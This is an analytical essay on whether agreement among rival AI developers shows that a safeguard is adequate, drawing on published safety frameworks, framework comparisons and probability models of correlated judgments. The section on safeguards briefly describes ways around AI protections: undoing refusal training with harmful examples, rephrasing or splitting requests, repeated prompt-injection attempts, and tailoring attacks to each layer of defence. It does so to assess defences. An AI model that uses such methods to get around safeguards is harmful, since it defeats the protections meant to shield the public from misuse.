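# When agreement among competing AI developers is evidence that a safeguard is adequate

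## The argument from agreement and the terms it uses

The argument from agreement is that several competing AI developers have each judged a safeguard good enough, so it probably is good enough. Patients reason the same way when they trust a diagnosis from three doctors more than a diagnosis from one, and they are usually right to. Whether this reasoning works for AI safeguards depends on what the developers judged and how they reached their judgments.

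### Developers, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, severe risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

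Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the general scheme, in which a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to specific measures at each, and is prepared to pause if those measures are not in place. This scheme is attractive because the company decides what it will do before it has a finished product it would like to sell.

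The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members do this in two stages. First, a developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, assesses how well they work, and decides whether the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) is acceptable. This last decision is the judgment of adequacy that the argument depends on.

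The company itself judges whether a safeguard is adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". These details may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

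### The main kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure meant to lower a stated risk. Developers use half a dozen main kinds:

- Data filtering. The developer deletes documents about weapons development from the text on which it trains the model.
- Refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline when a user asks for, say, bomb-making instructions.
- Misuse filters. A separate program, usually known as a classifier, scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
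- Access controls. The developer verifies that a user is a working biologist before it gives her a less restricted version.
- Protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's output, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A developer might encrypt them and require several employees to approve any access.
- Isolation of test environments. The developer trains and tests a model inside a sandbox, a closed computer environment, with no connection to the live internet.

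The developers admit that none of these works perfectly. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training, and that a user can get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into steps. Filtering the training data can remove useful knowledge, because much of the biology that helps an attacker also helps someone developing a vaccine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

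Developers stack safeguards in layers. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in ten, and human reviewers miss one in five of those that get past it. Together they miss one in fifty. If the developer can tolerate one miss in forty, the filter is inadequate alone but adequate with the reviewers. For the argument from agreement, then, "the safeguard" that developers agree about has to be the whole stack, or at least a layer together with the others it depends on. Multiplying the miss rates is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of clever requests as of clumsy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research for policymakers, cites work in which attackers beat several layers by designing an attack for each.

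### What "adequate" means

A safeguard is adequate if it keeps the remaining risk below a stated tolerance, for a stated model, use and period. For example, a company that offers a model to the public through its website might claim that a specific set of filters on that model keeps the chance that anyone obtains decisive help with a biological weapon below 1 in 10,000 over the next twelve months.

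If any part changes, the claim needs checking again. If the company lets people download the weights, they can run the model without the filters. A more capable model might make the same leak far more dangerous. Even if the model and its use stay the same, attackers keep learning, which is why Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects its protections against known biological and chemical weapons to keep meeting its standard but does not guarantee that they will.

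Developers rarely state adequacy this fully. OpenAI refers to risks it has "sufficiently minimized" and to "acceptable levels", but gives no probability when it explains how it accepts residual risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. This imprecision reflects a gap in the field, which Bengio and colleagues report lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking capabilities to those levels, and choosing safeguards to match. But without a stated tolerance, one developer may accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 1,000,000, and both will call the safeguard adequate.

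It's easy to confuse adequacy with two other properties, being common and being the best available.

A safeguard can be common practice and still be inadequate. For example, five companies might use the same filter even though it leaves a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe, which is too high for anyone whose tolerance is 1%. The risk would still be 3% if a sixth company adopted the filter.

Google comes close to treating common practice as adequate. It recommends a level of security for the weights of a model that has crossed a threshold, but it can instead assess the security as adequate because, for instance, it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. This has a sensible rationale, since stronger security for one model prevents less harm if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer. Google applies similar reasoning to releases,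 holding that a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

A developer can add little risk while the total risk is still terrible, so "we add little risk" does not establish that "the remaining risk is below our tolerance." Justifying security by comparison with other developers can also be circular. If each of five developers justifies its security by pointing to the other four, all five will have judged their security adequate without that reasoning testing whether it is.

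Some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers provide similar protection, which gives Google another reason to care what its rivals do. That is a good reason to want everyone to adopt a safeguard that works, but it is not evidence about whether a particular safeguard works.

The best available safeguard can be inadequate too. In a prompt injection attack, someone feeds a model text crafted to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that, by developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers allowed ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had roughly a 7% chance of success, since 0.93^10 is about 0.5. Stopping 93% of attempts may have been about as well as anyone could do at the time. That might be adequate for a shopping assistant, but not as the only safeguard on a weapon, because a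 determined attacker will try ten times.

Anthropic builds this gap into its policy. One column of its main table lists what the company plans to do, and the next lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic aspires to the second list but says it cannot commit to it alone, since pausing while its rivals carried on might leave the world less safe. At some thresholds it expects to satisfy both columns. But at the threshold where AI could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks the industry would need a strong argument that not even users backed by powerful states could exploit stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. The company's own security plan at that point includes research into how unprecedented levels of protection might be reached. An honest account of what a responsible company can do therefore doesn't establish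 what safety requires.

### The argument in three steps

With the terms in place, the argument goes as follows, where S is some safeguard or set of safeguards:

1. Competing developers each judge S adequate.
2. They would probably not all do so if S were inadequate.
3. So S is probably adequate.

The first premise is a matter of record, at least in principle. If a company's framework forbids release until the risks are acceptable, and the company then releases the model, it has judged its safeguards adequate, whether or not it uses that word. But each developer judges its own version of S on its own model. OpenAI, for example, does not normally certify Anthropic's filters. So S has to name something the companies share, such as a filtering method or a level of security.

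The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is attractive because the companies are rivals. They employ different staff, who run tests on different models. They also have reasons to find fault with one another, since a company that exposes a hole in a competitor's safeguards may win customers or look more responsible by comparison. If companies with these incentives still reach the same answer, the natural explanation is that the answer is right. Agreement is also not automatic in this field. Anthropic cautions that one actor's view of good risk assessment and mitigation may be very different from another's.

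A rival with a reason to find fault with a safeguard may still lack the means. An outsider can probe a competitor's public filter by sending it requests, but cannot easily inspect how the competitor guards its weights or isolates its tests. A rival's silence about those safeguards is weak evidence that they are adequate, because the rival may not know enough to criticize them.

The companies also cooperate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three are exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body might well produce better safeguards, but if three companies negotiate a standard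 together and then each declare it adequate, their rivalry is no longer much reason to treat the declarations as three separate findings.

The inference is worth getting right because others lean on it too, including lawmakers who write references to industry practice into statutes.

### What one developer's judgment is worth

The word "probably" in the second premise leaves a number unstated. The likelihood ratio makes that number explicit. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

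Start with a single developer. Suppose that it says "adequate" with probability 0.9 when S is adequate and with probability 0.3 when S is not. These figures are made up, though not absurd: the developer usually recognises a good safeguard and lets through a bad one about a third of the time. The likelihood ratio of its approval is

$$\frac{P(\text{says "adequate"} \mid S \text{ is adequate})}{P(\text{says "adequate"} \mid S \text{ is inadequate})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3.$$

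A belief is updated by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1 ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Counting cases gives the same result. If 100 of 200 safeguards are adequate, the developer approves 90 of those and 30 of the other 100, so 90 of its 120 approvals, or 75%, are correct.

With these numbers, a rejection would move the odds further than an approval would. The developer rejects 10 of the good safeguards and 70 of the bad ones, so a rejected S would have only a 12.5% chance of being adequate.

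The rate at which a developer approves inadequate safeguards matters more than the 0.9. A developer that approves 90% of adequate safeguards and 80% of inadequate ones has a ratio of only 1.125, so its approval raises a 50% probability of adequacy to about 53%. If it approves everything, the ratio is 1 and its approval is no evidence. The case for rivalry is, in effect, a claim that competition lowers the rate of mistaken approvals. If fear of exposure by competitors lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio rises to 9 and the probability to 90%. If competition mainly makes the company hurry, the rate rises and approval becomes weaker evidence.

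The three-step argument also leaves out how likely S was to be adequate before the developer approved it, which affects the conclusion. Suppose that S is a new kind of safeguard against a new kind of threat, and that experience suggests only one in five such measures works at first. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and approval with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. S is still more likely than not to be inadequate, even though the developer's approval was evidence that it is adequate.

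Agreement among more developers can provide more evidence, but only to the extent that each judgment adds information the others don't. Four things can weaken the argument. The developers may agree only in wording, using the same phrase for different safeguards or different tolerances. They may rely on a common source, such as a template, adviser or test, so that a single mistake affects all of them. They may share an incentive to approve, because each loses time and money when it finds its own safeguards inadequate. They may also lack outcome feedback, meaning real-world results that show whether an earlier judgment of adequacy was right, so they could all keep making the same error without finding out.

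## What the developers agree about

The first premise of the argument is that competing developers each judge a safeguard adequate. Much of the agreement in the industry resembles this but is weaker. Developers may agree only to have a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. They may also agree on its specification, such as what the filter must block and how often it may fail. And they may agree that a filter built to that specification keeps the risk low enough. The premise requires this last kind of agreement, but the published frameworks mostly show only that developers agree to have a safeguard.

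### Agreement to have a practice

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the fullest count, comparing twelve developers' frameworks on nine elements. All twelve include deployment mitigations (filters, access limits and other measures against misuse), some kind of accountability, and a way to update the policy. All except Naver, a South Korean internet company, include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit to full capability elicitation, which means testing a model hard enough to avoid underestimating what it can do.

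Some of these gaps matter more than you would guess from the counts. A capability threshold triggers stronger safeguards only if the tests find the capability, but two of the nine developers with thresholds, xAI and the start-up Magic, don't undertake full elicitation. Only six developers have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has four.

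METR found closer agreement when it looked at fewer companies. In August 2024, the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described what the three existing frameworks had in common, and all three used capability thresholds. The twelve are also a selected group, because a company that sees little need for such safeguards can publish nothing and so is not counted. Twenty companies have promised to publish a framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

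All twelve developers have a filter, but this is weak evidence that the filters are adequate, because a developer would probably install one even if it weren't adequate, since a poor filter is usually better than none. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a developer would install a filter with probability 0.98 if the available filters were adequate and 0.95 if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so one developer's decision to install a filter would raise a 50% probability of adequacy to about 51%.

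The developers also guard against different risks. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research. Meta and G42 cover only cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, while Google and NVIDIA also cover manipulation. Cohere focuses on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Two companies can therefore both get a tick under "deployment mitigations" when one is protecting against a pandemic and the other against insecure code.

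### Agreement on the specification

Developers that guard against the same risk often set different thresholds for it. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningfully more help with a biological threat than the tools of 2021 did. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks described in its framework. Google measures the additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a new model explains a dangerous procedure clearly, but a free model already on the internet explains it just as well. The new model may cross OpenAI's threshold, because nothing in 2021 could do this, but not Meta's, because the free model can do it too.

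The developers also disagree about what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in losses. A biological attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's framework, although it would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

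In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much the same twelve frameworks specify. They work at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management. They couldn't score Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have neither signed the Seoul pledge nor published a framework. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for addressing it partly and with few details, and 100% for meeting it to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

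Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The six developers that have all nine of METR's elements score between 18% and 34%, so a framework can include every element and still contain little detail. The same contrast appears in individual practices.

| Practice | Number of frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | Scores from Stelling and colleagues |
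|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 10% to 40% |
| Accountability | 12 | Seven developers score 0% on internal audit |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 0% to 74% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Eight developers score 10% or less on numerical thresholds |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Four developers score 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 0% to 90% |

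xAI is a good example of the difference. METR counts it among the eleven developers with security for model weights. Stelling and colleagues give it 0% for its security measures, because it states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon gets 74% for nearly three pages that go as far as naming the encryption standards. Both companies have the practice, but only Amazon has published anything that a rival could examine and agree with.

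The study's "peer ceiling" indicates how far the specifications differ overall. It is the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best provision on each criterion from whichever company had it. For example, if one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 40%. A developer that copied the 80% provision and the 60% provision would average 70%. If the two frameworks were identical, copying would gain nothing. A large gap between the ceiling and the typical score therefore means that the frameworks differ a lot, though much of the difference comes from one company leaving out what another includes rather than from open contradiction.

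The study gives the ceiling as 51% in its abstract and 54% in its results and conclusion. The discrepancy comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. Averaging the four areas gives 51% with the lower number and 54% with the higher. The higher figures are almost certainly right. OpenAI alone scores 28% in risk analysis, so a ceiling of 28% would mean that no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion there. But on the criterion of stating how secure a company's weights must be, G42 scores 90% and OpenAI scores 10%.

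The ceiling, 54%, is three times the median. The good provisions are also spread across companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta). The leaders may have something to learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company with weaker models can publish ambitious commitments more easily because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

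### Agreement that the safeguards are enough

The frameworks are similar mainly in what they omit about whether safeguards are enough. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that shows its deployment measures meet its own thresholds. Six developers share the top score of 25%, which they earned mostly for a promise to test safeguards or a process for testing them. To go further, a developer would have to state a target, such as that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its filter succeed, and explain why meeting that target keeps the risk within its tolerance. No developer scores above 10% for measurable targets of this kind, and none states its tolerance as a probability of a given harm.

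Because even the top score is low, a developer also couldn't close this gap by copying a rival. Outside verification doesn't close it either, since only OpenAI and G42 describe any for deployment measures, and both leave it to their own discretion.

The companies may well have evidence that isn't in their frameworks. A framework is a policy, and test results for a particular model can appear elsewhere or stay inside the company. Anthropic, for instance, produced a separate report on its safeguards in May 2025. But without a published target, outsiders can't tell whether such evidence is good enough.

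Even a fairly specific threshold may not settle whether a model needs the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) had hoped its thresholds would help create consensus about risks across the industry, and concedes that this mostly didn't happen. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk, the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

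When Anthropic could not rule out a danger, it adopted the stronger safeguards as a precaution, which seems sensible. If several companies do the same, they will end up with similar filters because none of them can rule out the danger. An observer could easily mistake that similarity for a shared finding that the filters are enough to contain the danger.

SaferAI scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and the two can differ in either direction. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. A company with strong safeguards and a brief framework would score too low. SaferAI also checked whether a process was present but not whether it was any good, so a developer could score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

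The benchmark is open to argument. Its criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and Stelling and colleagues present them as something to aspire to. Nobody yet knows how well these practices carry over to AI. For example, a filter can work without a dedicated risk officer, though having one may be a good idea. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google 20%. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. But the ranking matters less to the argument from agreement than the near-absence of targets, tolerances and proof, and a fair amount of regrading would not change that finding.

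### Frameworks revised in 2026

Both comparisons used an old version of Anthropic's framework. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that language. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, attribute the change mainly to the company's worry about pausing while its rivals carried on. If METR repeated its count by the same rules and nothing else had changed, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting development would probably fall from eight to seven, and the number with conditions for halting deployment from nine to eight.

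However, the earlier agreement was looser than it looked. A footnote in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. So at least one of the developers METR counted as having conditions for halting could have set them aside in some circumstances.

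Other changes would not show up in such a tally. Anthropic keeps its existing security for model weights, but it has moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. METR would still count Anthropic as having weight security. Stelling and colleagues found similar shifts in 2025. Google had illustrated "substantially accelerating" AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, but replaced that example with acceleration from "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to outside testing of its safeguards.

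The risks that the policies cover have also changed. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer refers to cyber operations. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Whether OpenAI and Google agree about manipulation may therefore depend on which OpenAI document one reads.

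Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) is low and that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. This is probably the closest any developer has come to publishing a judgment of adequacy that an outsider can dispute step by step. Williams and Freund observe that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way, so there is no similar judgment to compare it with. They also caution that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

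A comparison like this goes out of date quickly. By July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the August Risk Report covers updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A framework also doesn't reliably predict what its developer will do. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so a count of developers with such commitments would have excluded it. Nine months later, in November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

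### How a joint text can hide disagreement

Parties that sign the same statement may not all believe it. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty examines a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences assembled in the 1950s to advise on acceptable doses of radiation. The geneticists disagreed, but airing their disputes risked damaging the panel's credibility and authority. They had to weigh reporting their differences accurately against making a recommendation they could all support. Beatty argues that experts may publicly endorse a position as one they jointly accept, even though they don't all hold it individually.

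Suppose three experts would privately set a limit at 5, 10 and 40 units, and they all sign a report that recommends 10. Only one of them arrived at 10, but a reader who sees three signatures may think they all did. The signatures show that all three would accept 10, which is useful to know, but one of them thinks the limit should be 5.

AI companies have signed joint texts, such as the Seoul commitments. Companies with very different tolerances for risk can all sign a text that uses words like "severe" and "acceptable" without changing their minds. A company's decision to release a model can also hide disagreement within the company. OpenAI's leadership can even decide without the participation of its Safety Advisory Group. If that group were split five to four over whether a filter was good enough, the public would see only that OpenAI had released the model.

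External evaluators might reveal such doubts, but Stelling and colleagues score all twelve developers 0% on committing to let these evaluators report without interference or suppression.

Beatty's case applies only partly to AI developers. The geneticists he studied negotiated a single text, whereas each developer writes its own framework, and a study of radiation experts doesn't show that a particular AI company is concealing a dispute. His analysis applies best to joint pledges, negotiated common standards, and decisions that each company announces as a single position. In those cases, an observer needs to know what the participants thought before they agreed on the wording.

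### The value of a common structure

Agreement on structure is useful even if it isn't evidence of adequacy, because it makes companies comparable. Most developers name their risks, set thresholds and list safeguards, so outsiders can compare the documents and see who has left something out. Google had previously published a more precise threshold, so Stelling and colleagues could show that its threshold had become vaguer. METR says it doesn't endorse the frameworks on its list but hopes that collecting them will enable more comparison and critique.

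Comparing developers' safeguards can also improve them. Once one company commits to a specific measure, its rivals find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical or premature. Other developers can find measures to adopt or criticise in Amazon's three pages on security, but not in xAI's single phrase.

However, if every company organises its framework around the same few dangers, all twelve frameworks can omit a danger outside that list, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Nine of the twelve developers score 0% on committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the other three score at most 10%. This is a good reason to heed Williams and Freund's warning that the industry shouldn't settle prematurely on one approach.

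## How much correlated judgments are worth

Suppose five developers each judge a safeguard S adequate, and each approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the example above. If the developers judged independently, their agreement has a combined ratio of 243. If four of them copied the fifth, the ratio is still 3. Real cases usually fall between these values, depending on how likely the developers are to make the same mistakes.

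### Independent judgments

Conditional independence means that, given whether S is adequate, one developer's judgment tells nothing further about another's. Let A and B be the events that two developers say "adequate". Their judgments are conditionally independent if

$$P(B \mid A,\ S \text{ adequate}) = P(B \mid S \text{ adequate})$$

and the same holds when S is inadequate.

Developers can meet this condition and still agree often. Say half of all safeguards like S are adequate. The second developer then approves 60% of them overall. But a safeguard the first has approved has a 75% chance of being adequate, so the second will approve it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The first approval makes the second more likely even if the companies have no contact, because both approvals depend on whether the safeguard is adequate. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* makes the same point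 with two students who each get five-sixths of a true-or-false exam right. They must agree on at least two-thirds of the answers, even if neither copies.

If the developers' judgments are independent given whether the safeguard is adequate, their probabilities multiply. All five approve an adequate safeguard with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and an inadequate one with probability 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. Unanimous approval is therefore 3^5 = 243 times as likely when the safeguard is adequate, which is why agreement among rivals seems so persuasive. It would raise a 50% prior probability that the safeguard is adequate to 99.6%, and a 20% prior to 98.4%.

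The best-known result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates back to 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgments are independent given the truth, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of a five-person jury is right 68% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%.

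The theorem also implies that if each juror is wrong 60% of the time, a large jury will almost always be wrong. Developers could be wrong more often than not about inadequate safeguards even if they are good at recognising adequate ones. In the example, each developer approves 30% of inadequate safeguards, and a majority of five approves only 16% of them. But if each approved 60%, a majority of five would approve 68%.

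The theorem does not apply if the jurors' mistakes have a common source. If all 101 jurors believe the same misleading newspaper article, their majority is no more reliable than the article.

### A common source

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a common source, such as a flawed test that every developer uses, makes them all say "adequate" whatever the truth. Otherwise they judge independently, as before. The likelihood ratio for n unanimous developers is then

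$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^n}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3^n}.$$

The numerator is the probability that everyone approves an adequate safeguard. Either the common source makes them approve (0.2), or it is absent and all n approve on the merits (0.8 × 0.9^n). The denominator is the same sum for an inadequate safeguard. The results below assume a 50% prior probability that S is adequate.

| Developers, all saying "adequate" | Likelihood ratio | Chance that S is adequate | Chance that the common source was at work |
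|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 68% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.53 | 78% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.33 | 77% | 46% |
| 10 | 2.39 | 71% | 59% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 60% | 80% |

With five developers, the ratio is now 3.33 instead of 243. It peaks at three developers and then falls, so unanimous approval from ten developers is weaker evidence than unanimous approval from three.

Counting approvals among 1,000 adequate and 1,000 inadequate safeguards shows why. The common source leads every developer to approve 200 of each, however many developers there are. With three developers, all three also approve 583 adequate safeguards and 22 inadequate ones on the merits, for totals of 783 and 222. Going from three developers to ten can lower the inadequate total by at most 22, to about 200. But the adequate total falls to 479, because each developer judging independently wrongly rejects one in ten adequate safeguards, so at least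 one of the ten usually objects. When all ten approve, the common source is therefore the more likely explanation.

If developers never rejected an adequate safeguard, the ratio would level off at 1/0.2, or 5, instead of falling. More generally, if a common source has probability c of making everyone approve regardless of the truth, the ratio for unanimous approval cannot exceed 1/c, however many developers approve. An observer needs a ratio of 19 to go from 50% to 95% confidence in the safeguard on unanimity alone, so c has to be below about 5%. Even when c is 1%, the ratio for five approvals is 48, a fifth of what it would be if the judgments were independent.

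One dissenter can make the agreement of the rest more convincing. Suppose four of the five developers say "adequate" and one says "inadequate". The common source would have made all five approve, so it can't have influenced them, and they must have judged independently. Each approval then has its full ratio of 3, and the rejection has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. Multiplying the five ratios gives 81/7, or about 11.6, which raises a 50% chance to 92%, compared with 77% when all five approve.

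Dissent doesn't always strengthen the case for S. With two dissenters out of five, the ratio is 0.55, and S is probably inadequate. The result also depends on the common source always producing approval. If it makes each developer approve with probability 0.95 rather than 1, the ratio is 4.8 for four approvals out of five and 4.0 for unanimity, so one dissent still helps a little. At 0.9 the order reverses, with 3.7 for four out of five and 4.9 for unanimity. If a dissenter demonstrates an attack that gets through the safeguard, that matters far more than the count.

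Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in several settings, including police line-ups, where a witness tries to pick out the person who committed a crime. Drawing on experiments with simulated crimes, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the police biased the line-up, say by choosing other participants who look nothing like the description. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications, then declines as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

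Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom it unanimously found guilty. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, which isn't quite a statistical argument. Gunn and colleagues also concede that their curves for the court are unlikely to be exactly right, since the judges talked to each other. But under reasonable assumptions, requiring at least one dissenting vote does screen out trials that were biased from the start.

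Their cryptographic example is less about opinion but may be closer to how developers test safeguards. A computer can check whether a large number is prime by repeatedly running a test that catches a non-prime at least three times in four. In theory, 64 repetitions cut the chance of a mistake to 1 in 2^128. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory, after which the program may report every number as prime. The chance of this over a month is less than one in a trillion, but that is still more than 2^80 times the theoretical error rate. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the broken program gives the same answer every time. Similarly, five companies that each run the same flawed test a thousand times will all pass the same bad safeguard.

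A shared test can still provide evidence if it is less accurate than the developers think but somewhat better than guessing. Gunn and colleagues show that in this case confidence first falls, as observers come to suspect the weaker test, and eventually rises again as its results accumulate. They also show that the cause of the contamination matters. In another of their examples, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, but a few manufacturers used a process that makes the test come out "British" wherever the pot was made. If 80% of those manufacturers were British, a very long run of "British" results leaves an 80% chance that the pot is British, rather than 50%.

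For safeguards, the link could be reversed. If developers rely on a shared test mainly when a threat is new and hard to judge, they will use one more often for inadequate safeguards than for adequate ones. If enough developers then unanimously approved S, it would be less likely to be adequate than it seemed before anyone approved it.

### The effective number of sources

A source that sways either everyone or no one is an extreme case. Developers' errors may instead be loosely correlated, perhaps because their staff trained in similar places and read the same research. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources that each give a numerical estimate, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that a filter misses. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

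In the simplest version, every estimate is unbiased, every error has the same variance σ², every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, and the errors follow a joint normal distribution (the multivariate form of the bell curve). The variance of the average of n such estimates is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

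$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number for five developers | Limit for any number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred developers' estimates is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Suppose each developer's estimate of a safeguard's miss rate is typically off by 2 percentage points. Averaging five independent estimates would reduce the typical error to 0.9 points. With the correlation, averaging five would reduce it only to 1.5 points, and no number of estimates would bring it below 1.4.

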